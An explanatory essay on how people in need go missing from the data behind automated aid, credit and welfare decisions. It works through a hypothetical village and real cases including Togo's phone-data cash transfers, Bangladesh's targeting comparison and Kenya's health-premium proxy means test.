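# When the people an objective is meant to serve are missing from the data

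## How people go missing from the data meant to help them

Governments, lenders, hospitals and relief agencies use automated systems to help decide who gets cash transfers, loans, extra medical care or rescue. These systems need records of people both to learn from and to run on, so they can do little for anyone who lacks a suitable record. Survey statisticians call the basic fault undercoverage. *Coverage error*, a University of Michigan glossary entry, defines it as when some members of the population of interest are not on the list from which a survey draws. A survey's list is at least meant to cover everyone. Many automated systems rely on records that are by-products of phone use, borrowing or medical treatment, and the people they are meant to help often do these things least.

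### A village of 1,000 households

In a hypothetical village of 1,000 households, 300 are poor. Most households own a phone, but only half of the poor ones do.

| | With a phone | Without a phone | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Not poor | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| All | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

An aid agency wants to send cash to poor households. It has no list of incomes, so it uses a model that estimates which phone owners are poor based on their calling records, much as Togo's government did when it handed out pandemic aid. The model finds 120 of the 150 poor households that own phones. Households without phones have no calling records, so the model can't score them and they receive nothing.

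The target population is everyone the agency should make a good decision about, here all 1,000 households. The intended beneficiaries are the 300 poor households. Surveyors asked a sample of phone owners about their living standards and recorded who was poor. That recorded outcome is the label used to train the model. Recall is the share of people in need whom the system finds, and exclusion error is one minus recall. An evaluator is any person, test set or model used to judge how well the system works.

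An evaluator who has only the phone data will count 150 poor households, see that the model found 120 of them, and report a recall of 80%. But the whole village has 300 poor households, so the true recall is 40%, and the exclusion error is 60% rather than 20%. The error comes from the missing households, not the arithmetic. A better model wouldn't help much, because one that identified every poor phone owner would score 100% on the phone data and still miss half the poor.

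### What the records can measure

The gap between the two figures comes from a simple identity. For any group of people,

overall error = (error among the recorded × their share) + (error among the unrecorded × their share).

For the village's poor households, this gives (20% × ½) + (100% × ½) = 60%. The 20% comes from the phone data, and the 100% follows from the agency's rule of paying only households with a score. The shares of poor households with and without phones, ½ each, must come from another source, because a phone company does not know how many poor households have no phone.

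The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, splits population quantities in the same way. In his set-up, a researcher draws a random sample in which some outcomes are missing, and so knows what share is missing. The data determine the first term and the weights but "nothing" about the outcomes of the missing, so the researcher can only give a range for the population quantity. Suppose a census has counted the village's households, so that the evaluator knows 220 have no phone. Anywhere from none to all of those 220 may be poor, so the number of poor households lies between 150 and 370, and recall between 32% and 80%. Without the census, the evaluator could not set the lower bound of 32%, because any number of poor households might have no phone.

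Economists call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. The village's recall is not identifiable from phone data, however much is collected. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, quantify the problem for election polls. They consider a pollster who accounts for people who do not answer by taking the midpoint between the two extreme possibilities. The worst-case error of that estimate is ½√(r²/N + u²), where N is the number of people who answer, r is the share of the population who would answer and u is the share who would not. Only the first term under the square root shrinks as N grows. In a country with the village's proportions, where every phone owner answers and nobody else can, a poverty survey has a worst-case error of 11.7 percentage points with 100 respondents and 11.0 with a million.

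The usual response is to assume that people missing from the data resemble those in it. An evaluator who did so would apply the 19% poverty rate among phone owners to the households without phones, where the true rate is 68%. The evaluator would then count 42 poor households without phones instead of 150, and estimate recall at 62%. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, points out that this kind of assumption is non-refutable, meaning that no pattern in the observed data could contradict it.

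### Five ways of being missing

The village's 220 households without phones have no record. They are the coverage gap, the part of the target population that the data source cannot record. A person or group with no chance of entering a source is a structural zero for it. Counting such people takes a second source. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025), of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), subtract the number of people with credit records from the number of adults in census figures. They estimate that 7.0 million American adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record in December 2020. The Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* describe a similar comparison, in which the bureau divides population estimates from its own large household survey by independent estimates. With subtraction, any error in the count of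 records becomes an error in the number of people missing. In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 11.0% of adults had no credit record in 2010. The corrected figure is 5.8%, mainly because the earlier data lacked files that held only deferred student loans, debt collections or closed accounts.

A record can also hold too little information. In 2020 another 9.8% of American adults had a credit record that a commercial scoring model could not score, because it contained nothing recent or covered too few accounts for too short a time. A credit record too sparse for a reliable score is called a thin file. By Kambara and Luce's figures, people with such records outnumber those with no record by more than three to one. In the village example, the equivalent would be a household that borrows a relative's phone twice a month.

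People can also be in the data without an outcome. A lender has an application from everyone who applied, but learns who repays only among the people it lent to. Outcomes that exist only for people who received a certain decision are called selective labels. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted to treat two groups equally in the training data will treat them unequally in the population it is meant for. For example, if past lenders screened one group more harshly, the members of that group who got loans were unusually good risks, and a cut-off that looks fair for them is too strict for the rest of the group. Outcomes can also go missing later. In an example Molinari takes from Manski, a researcher interviews a random sample of homeless people and tries to learn how many have a home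 six months later, but can then find only some of them.

A record with the wrong outcome is harder to spot, because the file looks complete. If the village's model had learned from last year's list of aid recipients, a poor household missing from that list would have been marked "not poor" in the training data. The list would have been a proxy label, meaning a label used in place of what matters. The best-known example is using health spending to measure illness. A sick person who cannot get to a clinic spends little, and so appears healthier than they are.

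The remaining kind of record exists only if someone reports something. City hotlines for fallen trees and broken street lights work this way, and few calls from a neighbourhood may mean that it has few problems or that residents rarely report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses repeat reports to separate the two in New York and Chicago. Once a first call has shown that a problem exists, the number of further calls before the city fixes it shows how readily residents report. Reporting rates differed between neighbourhoods for the same kind of incident, and people reported hazardous incidents much faster than others. Problems that nobody reports don't enter the calculation directly.

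An analyst who opens the file will see a blank where a score or repayment outcome is missing, but no blank will show that a household has no record, a label is wrong or nobody made a call.

### Why need and absence often go together

Most of the records in these examples come from contact with an institution, such as a bank, clinic, employer or phone company, and poor people tend to have less of that contact. Lerman (2013) made this point early, in *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, by comparing two imaginary people. One is an office worker in Manhattan with a smartphone, credit cards, loyalty cards and an electronic toll tag. The other lives in Camden, New Jersey, works part-time for cash, pays his bus fare in coins and goes online at the library. Lerman worried about the "nonrandom, systemic omission" of people like the man in Camden. Engineers who treat errors in large datasets as random noise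 will wrongly expect this omission to cancel out.

Field evidence supports him, at least for marketing data. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, ran five field tests with fifteen data brokers, firms that sell profiles of consumers. Better-off people were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. The economist Catherine Tucker (2023) explains in *Algorithmic Exclusion* how a person can produce plenty of data and still have no usable record. To build a profile, a firm must join scattered records using a key such as a name, address or phone number. Poor American families move often, sometimes into shelters or short-term housing, so their addresses are unreliable keys.

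People in need are not always missing from the data. Neumann and colleagues found that the effects of race, gender and occupation varied by country and between online and offline data. The gap in phone ownership between the poor and others is also wider in the village than in most places. Its poor are 40 percentage points less likely to own a phone, whereas the World Bank puts the smartphone gap in developing countries between the poorest 40% of households and the rest at 8 points. Some institutions also collect more data on disadvantaged people than on anyone else. Kallus and Zhou note, for example, that arrest data come disproportionately from heavily patrolled areas. Someone therefore has to check each source to find out whether the neediest are missing from it.

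Recall can be overstated even when people in need are no more likely than others to be missing from the data. When a programme ignores everyone without a record, true recall equals reported recall multiplied by the share of intended beneficiaries who have a record. If the village's phone gap shrank to 8 points, with 82% of poor households owning phones, the same model would reach 66% of the poor, while the evaluator would still report 80%. With no gap and 90% ownership in both groups, it would reach 72%.

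### Tucker's algorithmic exclusion

Tucker uses the term "algorithmic exclusion" for cases where an algorithm cannot make a prediction about someone because it lacks data on that person. She distinguishes it from algorithmic bias with a standard equation, Y = Xβ + ε. Y is the outcome to predict, such as whether a borrower will repay. X is the information about the individual, β is the weights learned from other people, and ε is the remaining error. Bias is a fault in β, as when a hiring model has learned to mark down graduates of community colleges, whereas exclusion means that X is missing. Both failures occur in the village. Of the 180 poor households that the agency misses, 30 have a wrong prediction and 150 have no prediction.

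Tucker's policy proposal of December 2025, *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025), builds on that distinction. It compares the excluded person to a driver whose satellite navigation has lost its signal in a tunnel. The map may be perfect, but the device cannot locate the car. Tucker then describes a fairness audit that compares a lender's approval rates by race and gender. Applicants without a credit history or a stable address may never reach the stage at which the algorithm decides, so the audit has no decisions about them to examine. Her earlier paper had looked at a published framework for auditing algorithms and found that only one of its twelve components dealt with input data. That component covered whether the data were representative, but not whether they were absent.

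Tucker proposes treating exclusion as a class of harm equal to bias and discrimination. She would add it to the "bias, discrimination, and other harms" listed in a US Senate bill, the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2023, and require "representation audits" to identify people who may lack the data an algorithm needs. For the European Union's AI Act, she wants risk assessments and human oversight to cover missing data and missing outputs. Credit agencies could tell consumers which missing information, such as a record of rent payments, might have changed a decision. Tucker doesn't recommend what to do once an audit finds exclusion, but the 2023 paper describes one precedent from Boston. The city had an app that detected potholes from residents' phones as they drove. It saw that poorer districts would supply less data, and gave the job to its own staff.

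Tucker argues that statistical methods for filling in missing values need something to work from, and in many cases of exclusion "there is no row in the dataset" for the person. That is correct, but it is in tension with her argument that the audits would be cheap because missing data are "by nature, observable". A missing field is observable, and if a family without a phone walks into the aid office and a clerk finds no score for it, the office can log the failure. But if the agency just works down the phone company's list, nothing happens that anyone could log. Her audits would catch thin files and applicants whom the system turns away unscored. To catch people who never appear, an auditor would need an outside count like the census in the village.

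Absence can also protect people. Tucker exempts those who choose to leave no data, and limits her proposal to systems whose predictions benefit the person concerned, which rules out tools for tracking undocumented immigrants. Albert and Delano's *Algorithmic Exclusion* (2022) had already used the term in a different sense, for the way algorithmic systems treat marginalised groups in general. They argued that including everyone should not necessarily be the goal, and that whether to include people depends on who benefits from the technology.

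Missing predictions and biased ones are separate problems to diagnose, since retraining the model does nothing for the 150 poor households without phones. For the household, the two are harder to tell apart, because an institution that gets no prediction still acts according to some policy. In one of Tucker's examples, Google's advertising system kept showing ads for criminal-record checks beside names common among Black Americans, because people searched for those names too rarely for the system to learn whether the ads were any good. Its default in the absence of data was to keep showing them. The aid agency's default is to pay nothing. Whether that rule belongs to the system's specification, meaning whatever defines success for it, is open to argument, but changing the rule would help many more poor families. If the agency sent staff to find the 220 households without phones and paid all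 of them, recall would rise from 40% to 90% with no change to the model, though 70 of the payments would go to families that are not poor.

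## Welfare targeting and people who leave no record

A government that wants to pay only its poorest citizens has to work out who they are. Rich countries can look at tax and income records, but in poorer countries most people work informally and the state does not know what they earn. Many programmes there use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's living standard from visible traits such as roof material and assets. This requires questioning every household. Using phone records instead costs far less per household, but they contain nothing about people who do not use a phone. The harm depends on how many people are missing and how poor they are.

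### How Togo chose whom to pay

Togo is a West African country of about 8 million people, more than half of them below the international poverty line. In April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working, its government launched a cash programme called Novissi. People registered by phone and received mobile money in an account tied to their phone number. The government had no register of household incomes, so it first used the voter roll, which listed occupations, to target informal workers in and around the capital, and paid about 510,000 people there. It then set out with the charity GiveDirectly to reach the rural poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe and evaluate the method they developed for this phase in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

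The first step was to choose which of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, the programme would cover. Joshua Blumenstock, a member of the team, and other researchers had already used household surveys from neighbouring countries to train a model that estimated relative wealth from satellite images for every square of land 2.4 kilometres across. The team averaged these estimates in each canton, giving more weight to squares where more people live, and the programme covered the 100 poorest cantons. The canton averages had a correlation of 0.57 with household consumption as measured by a field survey. This step doesn't leave out people without phones, because a canton's average includes everyone who lives there.

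The second step was to pick people. In September 2020 surveyors phoned a sample of subscribers who seemed, from their phone records, to live in those cantons. About a third of the numbers led to a finished interview, and the team used 8,915 of these interviews. Measuring consumption takes too long over the phone, so the surveyors asked about assets and family members, and the team used the answers to calculate a proxy means test score. This score was the label, but it was only a proxy for consumption, since the formula explained about 48% of the variation in consumption.

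For each subscriber, the team also computed about a thousand statistics on calls, texts, contacts, movement between phone masts and mobile money. They trained a machine-learning model to predict scores from these statistics, then used it to score every subscriber. The correlation between the model's predictions and the proxy means test was 0.41.

Novissi had enough money for about 29% of those who registered, so the team tested how well each method found the poorest 29% of people in the phone survey. The phone model missed 53% of them (its exclusion error), fewer than any other method open to the government. Paying farm workers would have missed 59%, and paying everyone in the poorest prefectures, which are larger than cantons, would have missed 61%. The government's original rule of paying informal workers would have missed the most, 78%, compared with 70% if recipients had been chosen at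 random.

All these figures describe phone subscribers. The comparison was fair for Novissi, which paid by mobile money and could not have paid anyone without access to a phone under any of the rules, but it does not apply to a programme that can hand out cash. About half of rural adults in Togo owned a phone. If poor adults own phones at that rate, a phone model that identifies 47% of the poor owners reaches only 24% of all the poor. Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures would have reached 39% of the poor in the same survey, and with cash payments it might reach a similar share of poor people without phones. The phone model's figure rises to 36% if everyone in a household with a phone counts as covered, since 77% of rural households have one, but that is still below 39%.

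### Six ways to miss a payment

Aiken and colleagues list six requirements that a poor person had to meet to get money from the rural phase of Novissi.

| Requirement | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Have a SIM card and access to a phone | 50–85% |
| Have used the SIM card recently | 72–97% |
| Be on the voter roll | 83–98% |
| Try to register | 35–46% |
| Succeed in registering | 72% |
| Rank as poor in the phone model | 47% of the poor |

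In the first row, the low figure is the share of rural adults who owned a phone, and the high figure is the share of all households with at least one. Among rural adults, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. These numbers come from a survey in 2018 and 2019, and ownership had probably grown by the time of the payments. Several people could also register through one phone if each had a SIM card and a voter number, so some women without a phone could borrow one to register.

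Borrowing did not solve the second problem, because the model could score only SIM cards that someone had used to call or text between March and September 2020. 27% of the registrations came from cards with no such activity. Some people had probably bought a card to register, and others may have used a spare one. For the remaining steps, people had to hear about the programme and navigate a text menu. Successful applicants needed four attempts on average, and more than a quarter of those who tried never succeeded.

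Multiplying the six rows together would count the phone gap twice, because the share who tried to register is a share of all voters in the area, including those without phones. A rough estimate can start from all voters in the area instead. About 40% tried to register, 72% of those succeeded, and 73% of registrations had a score. Among poor people in the phone survey who had a voter card and had registered, the model picked out 61%. If poor voters got through each step at the same rate as others, about 13% of them received money. Nearly four in five would have dropped out before the model ranked anyone, so a better model could have done little for most of them.

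### A fairness check without the people who had no phone

The team also used the 2018–2019 survey to test whether the phone model treated some groups worse than others. Interviewers had visited 6,171 households across the country. Of these, 4,618 gave a phone number, and the team could match 4,171 of the numbers to phone records. The test covered only those 4,171. The team found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, and that differences by ethnicity, religion and age were small.

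The check could not test how the programme treated households without phones, because all of them were among the 2,000 households it left out. Households that gave no number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. Some households that gave no number may have owned a phone and refused to share it, but related work in Afghanistan found the same pattern. The result for women therefore applies only to households whose phone records the team could find, and does not cover the two-thirds of rural women who owned no phone. For those women, the largest difference in treatment came before the model was involved.

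More recent research has the same limit. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) compared models that use phone data to predict well-being in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predicted and actual household assets ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and for food security it was at most 0.17. They state that they did not consider people without phones. They write that this omission may do no harm when a programme sends mobile money to phone owners, but could make cash transfers to the rural poor less effective. Interviewers in Côte d'Ivoire surveyed people by phone, so the survey could not have shown who was missing either.

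### What an in-person survey found in Bangladesh

In 2023 GiveDirectly ran a cash programme in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh, that let researchers compare phone data with the usual targeting methods. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, started with a census of about 106,000 households. Interviewers then visited 5,006 of them and recorded what they consumed, to measure poverty without relying on phone data. The programme aimed to pay the poorest 21%.

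The phone model used records from all four mobile operators. The proxy means test used 45 traits, such as roof material, livestock and family size. For community nomination, 12 to 25 residents of each neighbourhood met, made a card for each household and arranged the cards on a string from poorest to richest.

| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found | Cost of screening one more household | Gain in welfare, with perfect targeting as 100% |
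|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | $1.25 | 58.5% |
| Phone data | 32% | about zero | 45.1% |
| Community nomination | 26% | $2.33 | 38.8% |
| Random choice | 21% | none | 32.6% |

The last column combines accuracy and cost. It adds up the benefit to every household and gives more weight to poorer ones, so an extra dollar counts eight times as much for a household that consumes half as much as another. After screening costs, a budget of about $5 million would have left $229 for each recipient under the proxy means test and $236 under the phone model. The extra $7 did not make up for the phone model's mistakes.

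Community nomination did badly on this measure, but the residents may have been aiming at something else. The organisers asked them to rank households by socio-economic status, and the residents were more likely than the phone model or the proxy means test to choose widows and widowers. In a later survey, 79% of people called the community process fair, compared with 45% for the phone-based one, though the two programmes differed in other ways, including how much was explained to residents.

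When Aiken and colleagues repeated the calculation with data from Togo, phone data performed slightly better, at 68.1% against 65.7%. Screening households in person cost more there, and the programme had more households to screen. The Togo data also left out households that the researchers could not match to phone records, whereas the Bangladesh analysis counted them as failures of the phone method. These differences affect the paper's broader estimate that phone data would be the best choice for social assistance programmes in up to 30% of countries (29 of 95), because in 19 of those 29, phone data are the best choice only when the Togo figures are used.

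Interviewers had visited people at home, so the researchers could also see which households lacked a phone. These households made up 4% of the sample and consumed an average of $6.49 per person a day, adjusted for local prices, compared with $6.15 for households with phones. The survey included only about 200 households without phones, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the assumption that people without phones are the poorest.

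GiveDirectly puts phone ownership among Bangladeshi families at 98%, but warns in its account of the programme that "the most vulnerable people are the least likely to have a phone". It says ownership is lowest among women, people with disabilities and the very poorest.

Most of GiveDirectly's account is compatible with the survey. The survey compared households, so a woman with no phone whose husband has one counts as living in a household with a phone. It also measured consumption, and people can be vulnerable in other ways. When the researchers asked people privately about their neighbours, a household without a phone was more likely to rank among the poorest, even after adjustment for its consumption. The average may also obscure some very poor households, since consumption varied more among those without phones. The two accounts conflict if GiveDirectly means that households without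 phones in this district consume much less than those with phones. On that point the survey is better evidence, because GiveDirectly gives no figures by group.

### Where to put people without a score

A programme that pays households in order of need has to rank every household it knows about, including those without a score. In the Bangladesh simulations, 6% of households had no score from phone records, either because they gave no usable number or because the operators had no records for it. Aiken and colleagues ranked these households last, so they would be paid only if money was left after every household with a score had been paid.

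In an earlier study, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) also tried the opposite rule, using data from a programme for the very poorest households in 80 Afghan villages. Among the households surveyed, 72% of the very poorest owned a phone, compared with 88% of the others. The researchers measured each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen household in need ranks ahead of a randomly chosen one that is not. Random order scores 0.50. Putting households without phones last scored 0.51, and putting them first scored 0.68.

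At the programme's actual size, however, it made almost no difference whether households without phones came first or last. Recall was 11% with them first and 12% with them last. The programme had money for only about 5% of households, and 16% had no phone, so putting those households first meant drawing lots among them until the money ran out, without ever using the phone model.

The village from the previous section shows how the budget changes the answer. Suppose the agency now has a census list of all 1,000 households. As before, 300 are poor, and the model picks 120 of the 150 poor households with phones. For simplicity, assume that every household it picks is poor and that it ranks the other 660 households with phones, 30 of them poor, no better than chance. In the lottery, each of the 220 households without a phone gets a random place in the queue. The table gives the recall and the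 number of poor households that receive money under two budgets.

| Place of households without phones | 120 payments | 300 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 120 (40%) | 128 (43%) |
| Lottery | 112 (37%) | 170 (57%) |
| First | 82 (27%) | 230 (77%) |
| Just after the model's 120 picks | 120 (40%) | 243 (81%) |

With 120 payments, putting households without phones last works best of the first three rules, because every payment goes to a household the model correctly picked. With 300 payments it works worst, because after the first 120 the agency spends the other 180 on phone owners, only about one in 20 of whom is poor, while 150 poor households without phones get nothing.

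An agency should rank a household without a score by how likely it is to be poor compared with the next household in line. In the village, 68% of households without phones are poor, so they should come after the model's picks, all of which are poor, and before the other households with phones. Real models make more mistakes. Fewer than half of the people whom Novissi's model would have selected were among the poorest 29%. If the village's model were that inaccurate, the agency should start with the households without phones, whatever its budget. In Cox's Bazar, households without phones were no poorer than others, so a payment to one of them would probably have been little more likely to reach a poor household than a random payment, and they should have come after the phone model's picks.

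To choose well, an agency therefore needs a survey that includes people without phones. According to the Afghan study, putting households without phones first may fail where people can hide a phone to qualify. Priority also helps only people the agency has on a list. Novissi took registrations by phone, so anyone who could not get hold of a phone could not register.

### Asking instead of guessing

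When agencies know little about a person, some collect more information instead of choosing where to rank them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to decide which homeless people get scarce housing first. The model uses county records to predict four events over the next year if a person stays homeless: a stay in a mental hospital, a jail booking, four or more emergency-room visits, or another spell of homelessness (Allegheny County, 2026). It has few records to use for people who have had little contact with local services.

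Allegheny County has a second tool for people who leave no record. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research centre in New Zealand, the tool combines records from homelessness services with answers to a few questions. The county's *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023) says the tool came about because local people worried that the records were inaccurate or incomplete. The answers give the county some information about people missing from its records, but only if those people contact it.

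The auditing organisation Eticas also reviewed the county's main model and found that its training data contained very few people under 18. Allegheny County (2020) reports that Eticas advised against scoring them at all. At about the same time, Eticas was auditing a much larger system that did the opposite.

### Scores for children outside the training data

That system was a national model for child welfare in a Latin American country. It scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven government sources, including the census and school and criminal records. Each month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) first published the findings in July 2026, in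 *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, without naming the country.

The developers excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, from both training and testing, but the system still scored them every month. This is an extreme case of distribution shift, in which a model is used on cases that differ from those it was trained on. A 17-year-old's score was based on patterns among younger children. For a child with no parental information, all 55 variables describing a mother or father were blank. The scores for both groups might be too high or too low, and the developers had no test results to show which. These scores looked like any others on the monthly list, so caseworkers had no reason to treat them with more caution.

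The auditors also questioned the label the model was trained to predict. The ministry presented the scores as a child's risk of having their rights violated. Nobody records that directly, so the developers tried five substitutes and chose the one the model could predict best, which was entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families. Another of the five might have been closer to actual harm. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. In the training data, these children had the same label as children who had suffered no harm.

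Neither problem showed up in the reported performance figures. The model had an AUC of 0.94, but at the alert threshold it caught 73% of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. The 73% applies only to separation, and only to the kinds of children in the test data. Nobody knows what share the alerts would catch among the older children or among children whose cases never reached the agency.

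Migrant children were probably underrepresented in the data because many had no national identification number. Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the foreign children were probably in greater danger and that the model was least able to recognise that danger. This is plausible, since a child with missing records has fewer entries that could raise the score. But the ratio alone can't confirm it, because it would look the same if foreign children really did enter protection programmes less often.

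Outsiders cannot check these findings because the full report remains unpublished, and Eticas had publicly criticised the system before auditing it. The exclusion of the two groups is the firmest finding, because it concerns how the developers built the model and requires no judgement about which children were in danger. Eticas recommended that the ministry record which children are migrants and use that information only for evaluation. The ministry could then compare results for migrant and other children in its files, but it would still have to look elsewhere for migrant children who have no file.

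## Why being in the data is not enough

When people are missing from the data, one remedy is to train the model on data that represent everyone. Kenya's public health insurer, the Social Health Authority, says it did this when it built the formula that sets premiums for people without payslips. The formula can score every household that registers, yet it seems to overestimate what most of the poorest households live on.

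### How Kenya sets health premiums

More than 80% of Kenyan workers have informal jobs. Since October 2024 they have had to join the public scheme and pay 2.75% of their household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about €2) a month. The authority estimates that income with a proxy means test. Each household fills in a questionnaire, and a formula estimates its income from 43 traits. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that governments in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests.

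The formula is a weighted sum. To set the weights, the authority used a 2021 survey in which Kenya's statistics bureau measured the consumption of about 17,000 households. Linear regression gave the weights that best predicted the logarithm of consumption per person, with separate sets for towns and rural areas. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) works through an illustrative example of a rural family. Owning a home raised the family's estimated monthly income by 3,287 shillings and owning a phone raised it by 2,970, while an iron roof lowered it by 1,710. The formula estimated the family's monthly income at 18,500 shillings, but the family had only 11,000, so it would pay about 509 shillings a month instead of 303.

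The authority has not disclosed the model's weights, but it gave reporters the list of variables and the type of formula after Kenya's ombudsman intervened, and they used these to rebuild the model. The international newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated with the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored and the Guardian, and published the results in May in *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The reporters fitted the regression to 80% of the surveyed households and compared its predictions with measured consumption in the other 20%. Because both groups came from the same survey, neither a coverage gap nor distribution shift can explain the errors.

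Lighthouse Reports found that the model explained 66% of the variation in consumption in towns and 46% in rural areas (R-squared values of 0.66 and 0.46), which is typical of proxy means tests. The model overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households and underestimated that of more than 60% of the richest. It failed to identify 39% of the poorest 40% of households and more than half of the poorest 25%. The error rate is higher for the poorest 25% partly because the group is smaller. Choosing 40% of households at random would miss 60% of the poorest 40%, while choosing 25% at random would miss 75% of the poorest 25%.

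Overestimating a household's income does not always raise its payment. Any household with an income below about 10,900 shillings pays the 300-shilling minimum, so an overestimate that stays below that threshold makes no difference. The rebuilt model may also differ from the real one, because the authority may have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions afterwards. People also fill in their own forms and may misreport. Still, academics at three universities reviewed the replication, and its R-squared values are close to those in a working paper by a researcher who helped develop the system. The exact percentages could be wrong, but any regression with a fit this modest would err in the same direction.

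Before the launch, IDinsight, a consultancy the authority had hired to evaluate the model, warned in a report quoted by The Elephant that the system was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households." IDinsight proposed sorting households into broad income tiers and then predicting within each tier, and expected a 7% improvement for low-income households. When the reporters tried this on the 2021 survey, the share of low-income households in the correct payment band fell from 54% to 47%. But IDinsight had collected its own newer data, so this test doesn't show whether its changes would have helped in 2024. The authority told the reporters in November 2025 that it was still using the original model.

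In its reply to the investigation, the authority compared the formula with the old insurer's charges. Informal workers used to pay a flat 500 shillings a month, which is 5% of an income of 10,000, while someone earning a million paid 0.17%, according to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026). The authority also said that it assesses 92% of informal households at 850 shillings or less, Nyambura (2026) reports in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*.

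The comparison with the old fee holds for a poor household whose income the formula estimates correctly. For the illustrative family, the error cancels the gain, since 509 shillings is slightly more than the old fee. The 92% figure describes what households are told to pay and doesn't measure what they should pay. A premium of 850 shillings implies an income of about 31,000, nearly three times that family's income.

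### Why the formula overestimates the poor

Suppose two rural families have identical houses and possessions, but one has lost its harvest and consumes half as much as the other. Because they give the same answers, they get the same estimate, which is too high for the poorer family. Families poorer than their possessions suggest are concentrated at the bottom of the distribution. In the Kenyan survey, one elderly couple in Murang'a County sometimes skipped meals for lack of food, but a covered toilet, a radio and the husband's year of vocational school raised their estimate.

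The size of the effect follows from how least-squares regression works. Let Y be a household's true log consumption, Ŷ the prediction and μ the mean. Least squares chooses the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. At that point the error, Y − Ŷ, is uncorrelated with the prediction, because any remaining correlation would allow a better set of weights. It follows that Cov(Ŷ, Y) = Var(Ŷ). Since R² = Var(Ŷ)/Var(Y), the slope of the line that relates predictions to true values is

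Cov(Ŷ, Y)/Var(Y) = R².

If that relationship is roughly a straight line, households with a true value of Y get an average prediction of μ + R²(Y − μ). Their average prediction is only R² times as far from the mean as their true value, an effect called regression towards the mean.

A household one log unit below the mean consumes about 37% of the typical amount. In rural areas, where R² is 0.46, the model on average places it 0.46 log units below the mean, at 63% of the typical amount, and so overstates its consumption by a factor of about 1.7. In towns, where R² is 0.66, the factor is about 1.4. If log consumption and the predictions both follow bell curves, the model would overestimate a household one standard deviation below the mean 86% of the time in rural areas and 76% of the time in towns. The reporters' figure of 80% is about what we would expect even if the Kenyan data had no special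 fault.

The authority can use the same mathematics to reply that, among households with a given prediction, true log consumption averages out to that prediction. But the predictions for households with a given low consumption are too high on average. Rescaling the predictions to correct this would mean they no longer matched the average true log consumption of the households that received them, unless R² were 1.

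Regression towards the mean also affects some poor households more than others. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to misclassify poor households if they had electricity, lived in a richer county or had a head who had finished secondary school. These traits usually go with higher consumption, so they raise the model's estimate even for a poor family.

### More households, better questions or a different objective

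Surveying more households of the same kind makes the weights more precise, but 17,000 households are already enough to estimate a few dozen weights well. An analyst at the Mandiri Institute, writing in The Jakarta Post (2026), built a simplified proxy means test for Indonesia from a survey of 343,000 households, about twenty times as many as in Kenya. The test explained a little over half of the differences in welfare and put about one household in four in the correct tenth of the population, compared with one in ten by chance.

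Indonesia also has records for nearly everyone. Its national social registry held 290 million individual records in July 2026 (Jumar, 2026, *BPS Sebut Angka Desil Bukan Penghasilan Absolut*), about as many as the country has people. But *Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget* (Khalisha, 2026) reported in September that the national statistics office had acknowledged a 23% error rate in the model that estimates household spending for the registry. That figure alone doesn't show how many poor families lose aid, because it could be the average size of the errors or the share of families placed in the wrong group. One complaint to the statistics office concerned a motorised-pedicab driver whom the registry had placed in the second-richest tenth, according to Ombudsman RI's *Ombudsman DIY Temui BPS, Bahas Akurasi Data dan Penentuan Desil* (2026).

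Nugraha (2026), in *The Government Provides Rp7 Trillion to BPS to Refine The Decile Data*, reports that the government has set aside just under 7 trillion rupiah (about $400 million) for the registry and an economic census. Some of that money could correct outdated records, which can affect a household's ranking. In one of the Mandiri analyst's simulations, recording a motorcycle and an air conditioner moved a household from the second-poorest tenth to the fifth-poorest. But updating the records won't make possessions a better guide to spending.

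Data from different places could help more. IDinsight said that Kenya's survey "over-represents middle-income households and has very few data points from poverty pockets", although the authority describes it as nationally representative. If possessions and consumption are related differently in those pockets, a new survey could improve the weights there. The survey also predates several economic shocks. If the authority gave poor households more than their share of the sample, the sample mean, toward which every prediction is pulled, would fall. The authority would then overcharge the poor less and undercharge the rich more, without having any more information about either.

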